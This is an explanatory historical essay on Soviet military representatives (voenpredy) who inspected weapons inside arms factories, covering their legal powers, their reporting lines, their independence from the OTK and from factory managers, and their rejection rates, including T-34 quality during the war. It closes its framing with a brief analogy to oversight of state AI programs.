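# Military representatives as quality inspectors inside Soviet and Chinese arms factories, and what they imply for oversight of state AI programs

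## Why armies put their own inspectors inside arms factories

A military representative is an officer or employee of the armed forces who works permanently inside a factory or research institute that supplies them and checks weapons before the military accepts them. The Soviet Union created the post in its modern form in 1930. China built a similar system in the 1950s, suspended it during the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976) and restored it in the late 1970s (Puska, McReynolds and Geary, *China's Military Representatives*, 2011). Ukraine, a former Soviet republic, still stations military representatives at its arms plants.

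Russians call the representative a *voenpred*, and the whole process of checking and accepting weapons *voenpriemka*, or military acceptance. Much of what historians know about it comes from once-secret files of the defense ministry, the industrial ministries and the Communist Party's auditors. Harrison and Simonov (2000) used some of these files in *Voenpriemka*, and Markevich and Harrison (2006) used far more in *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly*. The second study cautions that its evidence is heavily critical of Soviet weapons because it concerns whether the army got what it paid for, not how well the weapons performed in combat. By the end of the Second World War, Soviet weapons had a deserved reputation for ruggedness and firepower.

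### Weapons as experience goods

In 1970 the economist Philip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods. Buyers can judge a search good, such as food or clothing, fairly easily before paying. An experience good, such as a domestic appliance, is easier to judge by using it after purchase.

Markevich and Harrison argue that weapons fit the category of experience goods quite well. Testing a shell destroys it, so an inspector can only fire a sample and trust that the rest of the batch is like it. A gun or tank survives testing, but a firing range reproduces combat poorly, so equipment that passes there can still break down in the field.

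A recent Ukrainian case shows what can happen when an army discovers defects only by using its weapons. In late 2024 Ukraine recalled 120-millimeter mortar rounds from the front. The faults found at the time included bad fuses, weak propellant and packaging that let in damp, according to Kyiv Post. In April 2025 the country's security service, the SSU, announced that a state plant had sent the troops 120,000 unusable rounds, very probably the same ones. It detained two of the plant's managers, along with two officials of the military representation there whom it suspects of knowingly passing the batch. The case against the plant's former director and his deputy has since gone to court, and the count has risen to more than 233,000 rounds in two calibers, according to *The case of defective mines from the Pavlohrad Chemical Plant*, a report by the news site Censor.NET.

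Factory staff know about defects in a weapon before soldiers at the front do. Harrison and Simonov point out that production workers and managers know at first hand whether the steel was of the proper grade, whether anyone tested the components, and how accurately the shop finished the part. Soldiers know what the weapon is like to use. The defense ministry, which pays for the weapon, knows neither directly and depends on what others tell it. Managers have reason to keep quiet about a defect, since there is a good chance that it will never be discovered or that officials will dismiss complaints about it as soldiers' grumbling.

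### Why Soviet factories skimped on quality

Soviet authorities gave each factory a plan that set its output in rubles at fixed prices and came with written quality specifications. Managers could negotiate nearly all of these terms before the plan was settled. After that, their main way to meet it with less effort was to lower quality where the buyer would have trouble noticing.

Managers' pay also favored quantity over quality. *Short-Run Incentives and Myopic Behavior* reports that managers earned bonuses of 30 to 100 percent of their base salary for meeting monthly output quotas and often lost their jobs for missing them. The economist Joseph Berliner argued in the 1950s that these incentives led factories to rush production to meet each target and to put off maintenance repeatedly. Managers could be punished for bad work, but the punishment mattered little compared with the bonus. In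 1934 a "comrades' court" reprimanded the managers of aircraft factory no. 24 for poor-quality output, and they also received an administrative penalty. Three days later they collected bonuses for fulfilling the 1933 plan.

This tilt toward quantity exists partly because quantity is much easier to prove. Harrison and Markevich's *The Soviet Market for Weapons* distinguishes what a buyer can observe from what a buyer can verify, meaning prove to a third party. Anyone can count a hundred guns, but convincing a minister or a court that sixty of them are badly made takes time and expertise, and the factory will dispute every one.

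In most markets, a buyer who gets a bad product goes to another seller next time, and the fear of this keeps sellers fairly honest. The Soviet economy was a seller's market, where goods were scarce and buyers could not switch suppliers. Factories also could not go bankrupt, because the state covered their losses. The Soviet case was extreme, but arms markets in capitalist countries share some of these features, with one government buying from a few large firms that it is unwilling to let fail.

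Harrison and Markevich use an example to show how the seller can use this position. Suppose the army has 100,000 rubles to spend on guns, which come in two versions that look alike. A good gun costs the factory 1,000 rubles to make and is worth 1,000 to the army. A poor gun costs the factory 500 and is worth only 250 to the army. The army therefore contracts for 100 good guns. The factory delivers 100 guns but substitutes poor ones for some of the good ones. Each substitution saves the factory 500 rubles and costs the army 750. If finding and setting up another supplier would cost the army 45,000 rubles, the factory can make 60 substitutions (60 × 750 = 45,000) before the army would do better to switch. The army has then paid 100,000 rubles for guns it values at 55,000, and the factory has saved 30,000.

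Economists call this a hold-up, in which one party exploits the other's cost of leaving. The figures are invented, but the result depends on the cost of switching. If that cost were zero, the factory could not cheat. Harrison and Markevich therefore expect the problem to be worst with new weapons, for which the army had to find a willing factory and negotiate terms, and milder with models already in steady production.

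The army had other remedies in principle. From 1929 Soviet law made managers criminally liable for negligence over quality. The government tightened the law by decree in 1933, but by 1939 that decree was not being enforced, and the government tightened the law again in 1940. A buyer could sue for damages in the arbitration courts, but these were slow, and a supplier with no competitors could retaliate later. Long-term contracts might have helped, but the two sides rewrote their contracts every year, and Stalin could not credibly promise to uphold an agreement because he had the power to break it.

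The army could also have taken over the factories. In 1927 two of its leaders, Mikhail Tukhachevskii and Iosif Unshlikht, asked for a say in the defense industry's appointments, plans and investment, but they were refused and the army remained a customer. Markevich and Harrison attribute the refusal to Stalin's habit of keeping soldiers and industrialists at odds. Harrison and Simonov had earlier called the refusal wise, arguing that the defense ministry was in no position to manage industry and that civilian production in the same plants would have suffered.

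A customer who cannot switch suppliers can still inspect goods carefully before paying. Markevich and Harrison reason that bad experience is worth less to such a buyer, who cannot act on it by switching, so the buyer should put more effort into checking goods beforehand, even at high cost. Someone stationed in the factory can check the goods while they are still on the shop floor and document any defects, which helps to prove that the quality is poor.

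### Whom the inspector works for

This leaves open whether the inspector should work for the producer, for an authority above the producer, such as a ministry, or for the customer. Soviet industry had all three arrangements, and most of the evidence on the first two comes from a single institution, the OTK.

Every Soviet factory, civilian or military, had a department of technical control, known by its Russian initials, OTK. Formally, a factory could deliver only goods that its OTK had approved. The best testimony on how this worked in practice comes from a meeting of OTK chiefs at the ministry of armament on October 21, 1947. One chief said that when he labeled output substandard, the director ordered him not to scrap it and not to cut back on acceptance. As the director's subordinate, he had to comply. He said the director and chief engineer resolved 99 percent of disputes in favor of production,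 whatever the quality.

Directors could block or dismiss OTK chiefs who resisted them. When one OTK chief tried to cable the ministry to complain of pressure from management, the director stopped the cable, saying that an OTK chief could communicate with the ministry only through him. At an armament factory before the war, another refused to approve defective goods without the director's written instruction, which would have left a record of who was responsible. The director gave way, but dismissed the OTK chief two months later. Everyone at the 1947 meeting agreed that the ideal would be to remove the OTK from the director's influence.

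These speakers had a motive for blaming their directors, since the other explanation for bad goods was bad work by the OTK. But outside evidence supports their account. Auditors who visited an electrical factory in 1943 concluded that its OTK had no influence and that nobody there was accountable for substandard goods. Markevich and Harrison consider that audit fairly typical. They do not call the OTK useless, because that would make it hard to explain why the authorities kept it. The OTK did stop some bad goods, but military representatives found many defects in what it had passed.

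Reporting to the ministry did not make the OTK independent of the factory. Harrison and Simonov found that OTK staff in the defense industry of the 1930s formally answered to the industrial ministry but drew their wages and bonuses from the factory's funds, so they tended to sympathize with the factory's difficulties and give in to its managers. The ministry did little to counter this because it had its own output plan to fulfill. Ministers had to account to Stalin for quality and occasionally ran campaigns for it, backed by severe threats. But once the goods had been made, a strict inspector was an obstacle to the ministry's plan as well as the factory's.

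An official's explanation of why the Red Etna factory fell short of its plan in 1940 shows how this worked in practice. He complained that the OTK had begun "rejecting everything just to be on the safe side." So he had gone through the warehouse himself and labeled the goods he judged serviceable, and the OTK had a new chief, reputedly a sensible and capable worker. The old chief may have been overcautious, but we can't tell from a single account by the official who overruled the OTK. That official was himself answerable for the plan.

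Soviet officials argued about this choice in 1938. In February, Mikhail Kaganovich, the minister for the defense industry, proposed moving the OTK from the ministry's authority to the factory director's. He reasoned that when the OTK reported to the ministry, the ministry shared responsibility for quality, so a director with defective goods could shift some of the blame to the ministry. His plan would at least make it clear who was at fault. The defense ministry and most of its purchasing departments agreed in principle.

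Two officers objected. The head of the Red Army's engineering administration pointed to the civilian engineering industry, where the OTK already answered to the factory, and where managers simply overrode it when they had a plan to meet. He thought this less likely where the OTK was independent of the factory. The head of the vehicle and tank-armor administration blamed the drive for quantity too, and added that OTK staff were often worse paid and less qualified than the workers they checked. (Pay was still a grievance in 1947: OTK workers got the same basic wage as production workers, without the large piece-rate bonuses.)

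The engineering chief's comparison supports his case less than he supposed. He described quality control in engineering as just as deficient as in the defense industry, where the OTK answered to the ministry. If both arrangements worked equally badly, the choice between them cannot have mattered much. Harrison and Simonov reach the same conclusion for a different reason. Higher authority set the output quotas under either arrangement, and so had its own reasons to overlook defects. They judge that it mattered far more whether the inspector was on the supplier's side or the customer's.

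As the customer, the defense ministry had a stake in the weapons that the factory and the industrial ministry did not, because the armed forces would suffer first and most if the weapons failed. Other Soviet buyers also needed someone on the spot, and many paid informal agents, called *tolkachi* ("pushers"), to live near a supplier and press for deliveries. The authorities disliked this practice but could not do without it. Markevich and Harrison describe the military representative as a *tolkach* with legal status, and that status included the right to refuse the goods.

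An inspector who works for the customer can still have a conflict of interest, because the customer needs the goods delivered as well as wanting them to be good. Inspectors can be independent in two ways. They are independent of the supplier if their pay, housing, career and information do not depend on the organization they inspect. They are independent of the customer if they can refuse goods even when their own employer badly wants them delivered. The OTK chiefs of 1947 had almost no independence from the supplier. A military representative was more independent of the supplier in that the army paid his salary, but his superiors were the people waiting for the weapons. The same distinction applies wherever a government inspects something it has ordered for itself, as it would in a state-run AI program.

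## The Soviet military representative: legal powers, numbers and reporting line

The Russian army checked its suppliers' work long before the Soviet Union existed. Soviet writers credited Peter the Great with imposing military representatives on arsenals and shipyards at the start of the eighteenth century. The imperial artillery set up a system called military acceptance in 1862, and in October 1920 the Soviet government issued its own statute on the technical acceptance of military supplies.

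Harrison and Simonov date the modern institution to 1930 and think it misleading to trace it directly back to the tsars. They found no mention of this kind of military representative in official papers from before that year. They suppose that in the 1920s the army relied on ordinary checks on delivery, periodic visits to factories and a commission when something went wrong.

Part of Harrison and Simonov's case rests on a much weaker post, that of "military assistant" to the manager of an arms factory. The army's Revolutionary Military Council created the post in February 1926 and planned to send out no more than 16 to 18 officers over two years. One reason it gave was that the high command did not know enough about what the arms industry could produce. The assistants were to watch over current orders, preparations for wartime production and plant security. They could pass on information and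 advice, but had no say in whether the army accepted the goods. Harrison and Simonov reason that the post would have been redundant if military representatives had already been at work.

They also cite a complaint by Ieronim Uborevich, the Red Army's chief of armament, on January 17, 1930. He said the defense ministry still had no special staff to watch whether industry filled its orders on time or got new models into production. He may have overstated the gap, since he had an interest in showing that he needed people. He was the first holder of his post, which dated only from November 1929, according to the CIA's *The Role of the Soviet Deputy Minister of Defense for Armaments* (1984).

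The army had staff who received goods before 1930. Rules of February 1927 mention the purchasing agencies' acceptance workers. The following year a speaker for industry complained that the army had the same man deal with soap one day, hay the next and belts the day after. Markevich and Harrison report that at the beginning of 1930 the purchasing administration for "military housekeeping" alone had 263 local procurement agents. So 1930 is the starting date only for inspectors who stayed in the factory and had the right to watch the work as well as to accept or refuse the result.

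### The army's bid for control in 1927

The army had wanted much more than inspection. In the early 1920s it depended on 62 state arms factories with about 100,000 employees. At the end of 1923 they could make only 15 percent of the rifles it required, 16.5 percent of the machine guns and 9.5 percent of the cartridges. The army paid prices based on the factories' costs, but the factories did not disclose their cost estimates. By 1925 the Revolutionary Military Council was complaining of poor quality, high prices and constant shortfalls, while the industry's leaders blamed a lack of money and of firm plans. That June the head of the arms industry asked to be relieved of his post because he could not cope.

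Sokolov (2003), in *Before Stalinism*, argues that this experience made the Red Army staff enthusiastic about forced industrialization. They hoped a command economy would give them direct influence over the arms industry's personnel and resources.

In 1927, Tukhachevskii and Unshlikht openly asked for that influence. That June, the defense ministry sent the Council for Labor and Defense, a government committee, a proposal for new charters for arms firms. The charters would have given the ministry a say over managers, plans and investment, as well as in appointing chief accountants and approving each firm's reports and accounts. Influence over the accountants would presumably have given the ministry access to the cost records that the factories were withholding.

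The government refused, and only reminded the industry ministry that it had to involve the defense ministry's representatives in work on military orders. Markevich and Harrison think this failure most likely prompted Tukhachevskii to resign as chief of staff.

The army got its command economy a couple of years later, but it did not control industry. It could not choose factory managers, set a factory's plan, or count on a factory taking its order. Every winter the defense ministry went through what its officials called the "contracts campaign", which dragged on through January and February, and industry sometimes refused to supply an item.

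The army kept joint control over specifications, since the defense ministry and the industrial ministry agreed on each product's design and manufacturing process and neither could change them alone. But the army still had to find out whether factories followed the specifications, and the move to a command economy had quickly lowered the quality of Soviet goods. On February 11, 1930, the defense ministry issued its statute on military representatives, which Unshlikht himself approved.

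### What the statutes allowed

The army's own Revolutionary Military Council issued the 1930 statute as an order, but later versions had broader backing. The ministry of heavy industry and the defense ministry jointly issued the 1934 statute, and the ministry of light industry joined in issuing another in 1937 that covered transport and kit. The 1939 statute came from the Defense Committee of the Soviet cabinet, which stood above both the military and industry. Markevich and Harrison find that the rights and duties changed little after 1930. The 1934 statute mostly restated them and added a ban on rewards from industry.

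The producer remained responsible for quality. In an arms factory the director was personally responsible, and in civilian industry the responsibility fell on a special ministry executive for military orders. The military representative verified what the producer delivered, and the 1939 statute gave him several powers to do this.

**Access.** A military representative could enter any part of the factory at any time and see all documents on technology, production and preparations for war. Managers had to give him working space and equipment. He was also supposed to check costs, but factories were so good at withholding the figures that Mikhail Agursky, an émigré who wrote about the Soviet defense industry, believed representatives dealt only with quality. Harrison and Simonov, who cite him, say he was mistaken.

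The representative could check work during production, before goods were finished. A March 1930 document required him to report substandard materials, supply shortages, departures from the approved process or blueprints, missed deadlines, and poor work by the OTK, the factory's own inspectors.

In the early years this power was probably weaker in practice than on paper, because there was often no fixed process to check against. Skilled craftsmen in the arms factories worked by their own methods, and supposedly identical products varied from one maker to the next. From 1933 the defense and industrial ministries pushed the factories to adopt standardized drawings and interchangeable parts. They wanted lower costs and expected quality standards to become much easier to enforce. The conversion should have ended in 1935 but kept falling behind. That November an industry official told the defense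 minister that some engineers and skilled workers opposed it. Harrison and Simonov judge that the old craft tradition had disappeared by 1945, though they leave open whether the changeover brought all the gains its planners expected.

The military representative tested the finished goods and accepted or refused them on behalf of the defense ministry. Approval by the factory's own quality control department (OTK) did not bind him. If he refused the goods, the factory could not show that it had met its contract with the army.

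**Halting acceptance or production.** If goods were substandard, the representative could stop accepting them and, if necessary, stop the factory from making them. The statute barred him from using either power to pressure management. This rule was hard to apply because any stoppage put pressure on a manager with a monthly plan to meet. Whether a stoppage was lawful depended on the representative's reasons, and a manager who disliked it could always claim that those reasons were improper.

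Managers had no right to interfere in the military representative's work, but they could appeal to higher authorities. His refusal to accept a product therefore bound the factory director, but higher authorities could overturn it. An appeal moved the decision from the person who had seen the defect to officials who had their own delivery targets.

The military representative could use these powers to stop bad work, but they did not make him a manager. He still had no authority over who ran the factory or what it invested in, decisions the army had tried to share in 1927. He could not order the new machines or the better foreman that might have prevented the bad work.

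### The line up to the purchasing administrations

Under the 1930 statute, testers, technicians and craftsmen ranked lowest, followed by assistant representatives, the military representative for a factory or workshop, and a senior representative who might cover one large plant or a group of plants. The senior representative answered to a production-technical department in Moscow, which belonged to one of the purchasing administrations, such as artillery, the air force or armored forces. The head of that administration passed reports of shortfalls to the chief of armament.

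No industrial ministry official was part of this reporting line. In June 1938, Kaganovich, the defense industry minister, wanted military representatives to be stricter when inspecting engineering factories that were sending defective shell casings to one of his plants. He had to write to the head of the artillery administration to ask for this.

The top of the reporting line changed repeatedly. According to the CIA, the government abolished the post of chief of armament in 1936 and divided its work among other bodies, including the new General Staff. It revived the post in 1948 as a deputy minister of defense for armaments, moved the work back to the General Staff in 1964, and restored the deputy minister in 1970. The purchasing administrations were more stable. The artillery administration descended directly from its tsarist predecessor and survived into the 1950s, when it took on rockets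 and changed its name. For most of the period, then, the most stable authority above a military representative was the office that bought one class of weapon.

Because each administration kept its own people at its suppliers, a factory that made several kinds of equipment had several sets of inspectors. In 1943, some plants in Yaroslavl, northeast of Moscow, had representatives from as many as five army and navy administrations. The arrangement looked wasteful at a time when the front needed officers. The defense ministry rejected at least three wartime proposals to merge the inspectors into one body, one in 1941 and two in 1943.

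The ministry argued that a single inspection apparatus, independent of the purchasing administrations, would bring "a loss of accountability" and lower the quality of weapons. The argument had some merit. The 1928 complaint about soap, hay and belts concerned inspectors who had to judge too many kinds of goods, and an artillery officer who checks only guns will know them better. An administration that both bought the guns and employed the inspectors also couldn't blame a separate inspectorate when the guns failed.

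Markevich and Harrison take the refusals as clear evidence of how much the army valued its inspectors, since it kept them in the factories when it was short of officers at the front. That is a fair inference, although the purchasing administrations also had their own staff and influence to protect. The refusals also ruled out a merged body, which would have had some independence from the customer because its chief would not also have had to get guns to the front. The ministry did not address this in its argument.

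### How many representatives there were

Nobody has found a total number of military representatives for the early 1930s, but the army had trouble filling the posts. Engineers were so scarce in 1930 that it lowered its recruiting standards, and in November 1933 the government admitted that the acceptance staff did not meet the requirements of their jobs. Complaints about shortages and overtime continued through the mid-1930s.

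By April 1938 the military representatives had 1,695 locally hired employees. From this, Markevich and Harrison estimate a total of two to three thousand people, including officers. The figure for 1940 is 20,281, of which the ground forces had 13,791, about two thirds, and the navy had 3,004.

Some of that growth was certainly real. In 1930 Soviet industry delivered 10,500 rifles, 80 guns, 75 aircraft and 14 tanks a month. By 1940 it was delivering 120,000 rifles, 1,275 guns, 880 aircraft and 230 tanks a month, and each weapon was more complicated to check than its predecessor. Technical colleges were producing many more engineers, and from 1938 the army offered better terms. Still, a corps of trained inspectors can hardly have grown seven- to tenfold in two years. The two counts probably do not cover the same people, and the 1940 total includes every grade down to the testers.

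Harrison and Simonov guess that a typical team had 30 to 50 members. Dividing all the inspectors among the Soviet Union's 218 specialized arms factories in 1939 would give more than 90 per factory, but many inspectors worked at nominally civilian plants that also filled military orders. In the only local count available, the 16 factories in Yaroslavl had 144 people working on military acceptance in 1943, an average of nine per factory. They included 19 senior officers, 30 mid-ranking officers and 89 hired civilians. One city in wartime is a small sample, and its plants may have done less military work than most, but the figures suggest that many teams were far smaller than 30.

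Most of the military's inspection staff were not officers. At one armament factory in 1947, the artillery administration's team consisted of a lieutenant colonel, a captain and three hired staff. An OTK official there complained that they needed 40 minutes to take their "decisions" and could spend the rest of the day catching flies. He was hardly a neutral witness, but the army itself considered it normal for acceptance to take no more than half of its representatives' working time. They were not necessarily idle for the other half, since their job also included watching the production process and checking the factory's war plans.

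The supply network behind each weapon kept growing after the war. According to Irvine (1991), an analyst at the US Naval Weapons Center, the Soviet arms industry had 134 major final-assembly plants, supported by 3,500 other factories and installations.

### Representatives in institutes and design bureaus

The 1930 statute, according to its title, dealt with military representatives "in factories". By the 1980s they also worked at research institutes, design bureaus, test ranges and repair plants. Soviet industry generally kept research, design and production in separate organizations, so an inspector based only in a factory would not have seen a weapon until its drawings were complete.

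Western knowledge of this period comes from outside the archives, much of it from emigrants such as Agursky and the people whose interviews the American analyst Arthur Alexander used in the 1970s. The CIA's study is more systematic, but its analysts said they pieced it together from passing references in Soviet publications, classified material and analogies with other organizations, including those of Warsaw Pact allies. They were confident about where military representatives worked but much less confident about how decisions moved through the ministry.

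According to the study, a typical purchasing administration had separate departments for research and production, each with its own military representatives. The research representatives reported on work in institutes and design bureaus. They told managers what the armed forces needed, and told the defense ministry what industry could do and which new technology had military uses. The "military assistants" of 1926 had gone to the factories largely to collect such information.

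Before there are drawings, an inspector at a design bureau has to check the work against the customer's requirements. The CIA's analysts thought that the relevant armed service wrote the tactical part of these requirements, such as speed, endurance and crew size. The purchasing administration wrote the technical part, with limits on size and weight, the type of propulsion and any special materials. The combined document then went up for approval, and the deputy minister's staff checked whether the weapon could share parts with others and whether it could be made more cheaply. During the project, the purchasing administration monitored the design and engineering work and tested the prototypes, largely through its on-site representatives.

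Harrison and Simonov divide the quality of a weapon into whether the design meets the specification and whether the producers followed the design. A military representative in a factory could judge only whether the producers followed the design. He would have had no grounds under the specification to refuse a tank that matched the drawings, even if the design gave it an engine too weak for its weight. A military representative at the design bureau could raise that problem while it could still be fixed by changing a drawing.

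Checking a design takes more judgment than checking a part. A factory inspector can measure a gun barrel and show that it is too wide, but an inspector who doubts an unfinished design has to predict how it will perform, and the designer usually knows more about the subject. Prototype trials reduced this disadvantage by giving both of them results to examine, though only after the bureau had committed itself to a design.

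The job therefore called for engineers. A 1976 Soviet reference article said that most military representatives were engineers, and emigrants generally agreed that they were competent and "engaged in more than just monitoring", in the words of Peter Almquist, an American scholar of the Soviet arms industry. The historian David Holloway thought a representative and a factory director might form a "family group", with the officer using his influence to get scarce supplies so that production could stay on plan. This help was useful to the army as well as the factory, but it also made the inspector partly responsible for the work he was there to check. The same would apply to a representative who had spent years advising a design bureau.

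A design bureau's decisions could bind the factory for as long as it built the weapon. Agursky and his co-author Hannes Adomeit wrote that chief designers of military equipment often ignored the state's standard parts and demanded their own. The Znamia Truda aircraft factory in Moscow had to work to two sets of standards at once because the Ilyushin design bureau insisted on one of them. They wrote that a civilian plant would have rejected a design that called for nonstandard parts when standard ones would do.

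## What the power to refuse weapons achieved

A military representative who found bad work could report it or seek to have someone punished, but his main sanction was to refuse the goods, which Markevich and Harrison think was perhaps the only one that worked.

### How refusal hurt a factory

If military representatives refused enough weapons, a factory could miss its plan. Its workers and managers then lost bonuses, as did officials in the ministry above it, and the factory and ministry lost revenue. A missed plan also brought complaints and investigators, which managers who mainly wanted to avoid trouble may have minded more than the lost money.

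Refusal also made bad work easier to prove, because it turned poor quality into a shortfall in quantity. In Harrison and Markevich's hypothetical example, a factory with a contract for 100 good guns delivers 40 good ones and 60 poor ones. If the representative refuses the poor ones, the factory is 60 guns short.

Harrison and Markevich (2008), in *Contracting for Quality under a Dictator*, then work out what the two sides might settle for. The mixed batch cost the factory 70,000 rubles and is worth 55,000 to the army. For the same 70,000 rubles, the factory could have made 70 good guns. It could also deliver just 55 good guns, which would be worth as much to the army as the mixed batch and save the factory 15,000 rubles. Any number in between suits both sides better than the mixed batch. Harrison and Markevich argue that real disputes tended to end this way, with the army getting fewer but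 better weapons than it had ordered. The two sides then had to hide the shortfall from Stalin.

Representatives rarely got anyone punished. In 1933 one of them asked the party committee at aircraft factory no. 24 to hold to account the people responsible for "malicious toleration of defective parts", without success. Markevich and Harrison found only one representative who took managers to court, at naval armament factory no. 347. The court doubted the charges and sent the file back for further inquiries. The Communist Party's control commission (KPK), which audited factories, then chose dismissal instead of prosecution.

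Fines for late deliveries were negotiable. In August 1943 the tank ministry's head of financial accounting conceded that the army had every formal right to fine the tank factories. But the fines came to a substantial sum, so he asked his deputy minister to persuade the army not to collect them for the first half of the year. He blamed the delays on power cuts, fuel shortages and changes to the factories' programs.

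Factories could often recover even the revenue they lost when inspectors refused their goods. In June 1937 the finance minister, Grigorii Grin'ko, reported that the army still bought many weapons at provisional prices and settled the final price once the factory knew its actual costs. Those costs included the spoiled goods, so the army paid for work its own inspectors had refused. Factories also sold rejects to other buyers, and sometimes to the army itself for training. Harrison and Simonov point out that because goods were so scarce, a reject could easily sell for more than the official price of a sound item. In September 1937 the government ordered factories to sell rejects for less than sound goods, and for no more than 75 percent of the regular price if the army wanted them for training. But a review of aircraft prices for 1958 found that factories were still recovering their costs in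 much the same way, and still producing many rejects.

Refusals probably hurt a factory mainly by putting its production target, and the bonuses attached to it, at risk. A manager could recover the cost of a defective gun, but he still had to explain why he had delivered too few.

### How often representatives refused goods

A certificate dated January 26, 1941, shows how one KV-1 heavy tank was tested and accepted. The certificate appears in Tank Archives' *QC* (2013), a post on a website that translates Soviet military documents. The factory had tested the tank over 390 kilometers before presenting it. The armored forces' representative tested it over another 108.5 kilometers, while representatives of the artillery and signals administrations inspected the gun and the radio. The armored forces' representative then accepted the tank and put his seal on it.

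If a Soviet tank or aircraft failed a wartime test and the crew could not fix the fault on the spot, it went back to the factory for repair and then repeated the whole test. Inspectors stamped anything beyond repair as *brak*, or scrap, and the factory reused the material (Simonov 2020, *О качестве советской военной продукции в период Великой Отечественной войны (1941–1945 гг.)*).

The word "rejected" can therefore mean that an inspector scrapped an item or that he sent it back to be fixed, and a factory could present the same item many times. The rejection rate, the share of presented goods that the inspector turns back, thus depends on whether one counts items or presentations. In January and February 1934 the Tula gun factory made 3,000 carbines and presented them 23,000 times, or almost eight times each. The army accepted 800 rifles and none of the factory's 106 aircraft machine guns.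 If the 800 were all from this batch of carbines, the representatives had refused about 73 percent of the carbines but more than 96 percent of the presentations. KPK's auditors blamed the factory's repeated plan failures on quarrels over quality between its managers and the representatives.

The clearest comparison between military representatives and a factory's own inspectors, the OTK, comes from munitions factory no. 184, which made 6.6 million shell cases in the first nine months of 1940. The OTK scrapped 2.74 percent of them, or about 180,000. The military representative then scrapped a further 10.5 percent, or roughly 680,000. Markevich and Harrison write that representatives could outdo the OTK "by an order of magnitude", but here the ratio is nearer four to one. That is still a large difference, since both inspected the same goods. However, the OTK's staff knew that someone would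 check after them and may have been less careful as a result, so without the representative they might have caught some of the 680,000 themselves.

According to other reports from the same years, the military representative at aircraft factory no. 126 found up to 80 defects in aircraft that the factory's own quality control department (OTK) had passed in 1940. The factory's rejected goods came to 375,000 rubles in the first quarter of that year. In March 1938, representatives refused the entire monthly output of defense industry factory no. 205 because of badly installed electric plugs.

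Rejection rates were high before and after this period. More than half of the shells and rifle cartridges produced in 1931 were rejects. In 1946–47 representatives refused more than 40 percent of output at armament factories no. 74 and no. 286, according to a speaker at the 1947 meeting of OTK chiefs. He had little reason to exaggerate, since OTKs were supposed to stop those goods before they reached the representatives. For the 1950s and 1960s the only evidence is anecdotal, and it puts the rate at some factories between 50 and 100 percent of a year's output.

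Managers often complained that representatives rejected good items out of caution. In 1946, the director of factory no. 188 protested that he had to destroy serviceable goods, and a commission investigated. Its members came from the state control ministry, the artillery administration and the director's own armament ministry. After a long review, they concluded that every item was substandard. This is only one case, and the account comes from an OTK official, but the finding is more credible because the director's own ministry took part and had good reason to side with him.

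A high rejection rate could mean that a factory worked badly or that its inspector was strict. Markevich and Harrison have a small model in which it can mean both. In each period, the army expects the goods to be better than last time by a fixed amount, γ. It refuses a share of them equal to β times the gap between the quality it expects and the quality it gets. The factory responds by raising quality above the level it would otherwise choose, by α times the previous period's rejection rate. Once quality stops changing, the gap is γ, so the army keeps refusing a share β × γ of the goods, and quality stays α × β × γ above the factory's preferred level.

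If β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2, the army permanently refuses 10 percent of what it is offered. If it doubles γ to 0.4, it gets twice the improvement in quality but has to refuse 20 percent. In this model the army can't get better weapons without accepting a permanently higher rejection rate, because the factory slackens as soon as refusals fall. Two factories with the same rejection rate could also produce goods of very different quality.

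Figures for scrap are ambiguous in the same way. Simonov puts the Soviet arms industry's losses from scrap in 1940 at 755 million rubles, including 322 million at munitions plants. The arms industry accounted for more than a third of the roughly 2 billion rubles lost across all Soviet industry, perhaps because its plants did worse work, or perhaps because civilian factories shipped what an arms plant would have had to throw away. The army concentrated its inspectors where scrap was worst. In May 1942, more than half of the artillery administration's 14,329 acceptance staff were at plants making components for shells and mortar rounds.

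### What reached the front

Acceptance became hastier after Germany invaded in June 1941. Tank Archives translates a certificate for a T-50 light tank, dated July 31, 1941. The spaces for how far the factory and the military representative had driven the tank are blank, but it still went to a tank brigade.

From January 15, 1942, representatives had to test-drive only one in ten T-34 and KV tanks, for just five kilometers. They could also accept tanks that lacked a speedometer or a motor to turn the turret. These details come from Nikita Melnikov's book on the wartime tank industry, as summarized in Military Review's *Cracks in the armor. Defective T-34 for the front*, a popular article that is less reliable than the archival studies. If the rule was as described, a KV got far less testing than the one the representative had driven for 108.5 kilometers a year earlier.

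The best run of figures on wartime quality comes from a manuscript history of tank factory no. 183, which made T-34s.

| Factory no. 183 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted tanks free of defects | 7% | 14% | 29.4% | 49% |
| Average defects per accepted tank | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Accepted tanks that the representative had to test again | 36% | 13.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% |
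| Scrap as a share of the value produced | no figure | 2.22% | 2.08% | 1.49% |

All these tanks went to the army, so in every year of the table, more than half the tanks the representatives accepted had at least one known defect. The figures do not distinguish serious defects from trivial ones. Between 1942 and 1945, the share of accepted tanks with defects fell from 93 percent to 51 percent, while the share the representatives retested fell from 36 percent to only 4.5 percent. Either the remaining defects had become less serious or the representatives had become more tolerant.

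Quality improved greatly over those years, but military representatives were at the factory throughout, so their presence alone can't explain the improvement. Much of the trouble in 1942 arose because the factory had been put together from plants evacuated from five cities. Defects became rarer as its workers gained experience.

Other tank factories were doing no better in the middle of the war. Only 4.5 percent of the T-34s that factory no. 174 presented in August 1943 were free of defects, and more than half had at least three. Between April and August, military representatives there sent back about a tenth of the tanks for repair. At the Kirov factory in Chelyabinsk, the share was more than 20 percent. Yet across the tank industry, representatives accepted 99 percent of the tanks supplied in July 1943. By then, a refusal usually meant that the army would receive the tank a little later,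 with some of its faults fixed. One reason representatives relented was the army's need for tanks.

Troops found many of the remaining faults. In the summer of 1942, units reported that one in ten of the new tanks from factory no. 183 needed repair. The factory's military representative thought the units were reporting only a quarter of the defects and tolerating the rest or fixing them at their own expense. In April and May 1943, the army sent industry 77 complaints about cracks in tank bodies.

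Markevich and Harrison cite a dissertation by the historian Arsenii Ermolov that attributes 12 percent of all Soviet tank losses in the war to technical faults, with a higher share in 1942 and 1943. According to Military Review, the share for T-34s in the summer of 1942 was as high as 35 percent, mostly because of engine failure. This is compatible with Ermolov's figure because it covers only the worst period for tank quality. Neither figure measures factory quality alone. Melnikov thinks poorly trained crews caused some of the breakdowns, but not enough to explain such a high share.

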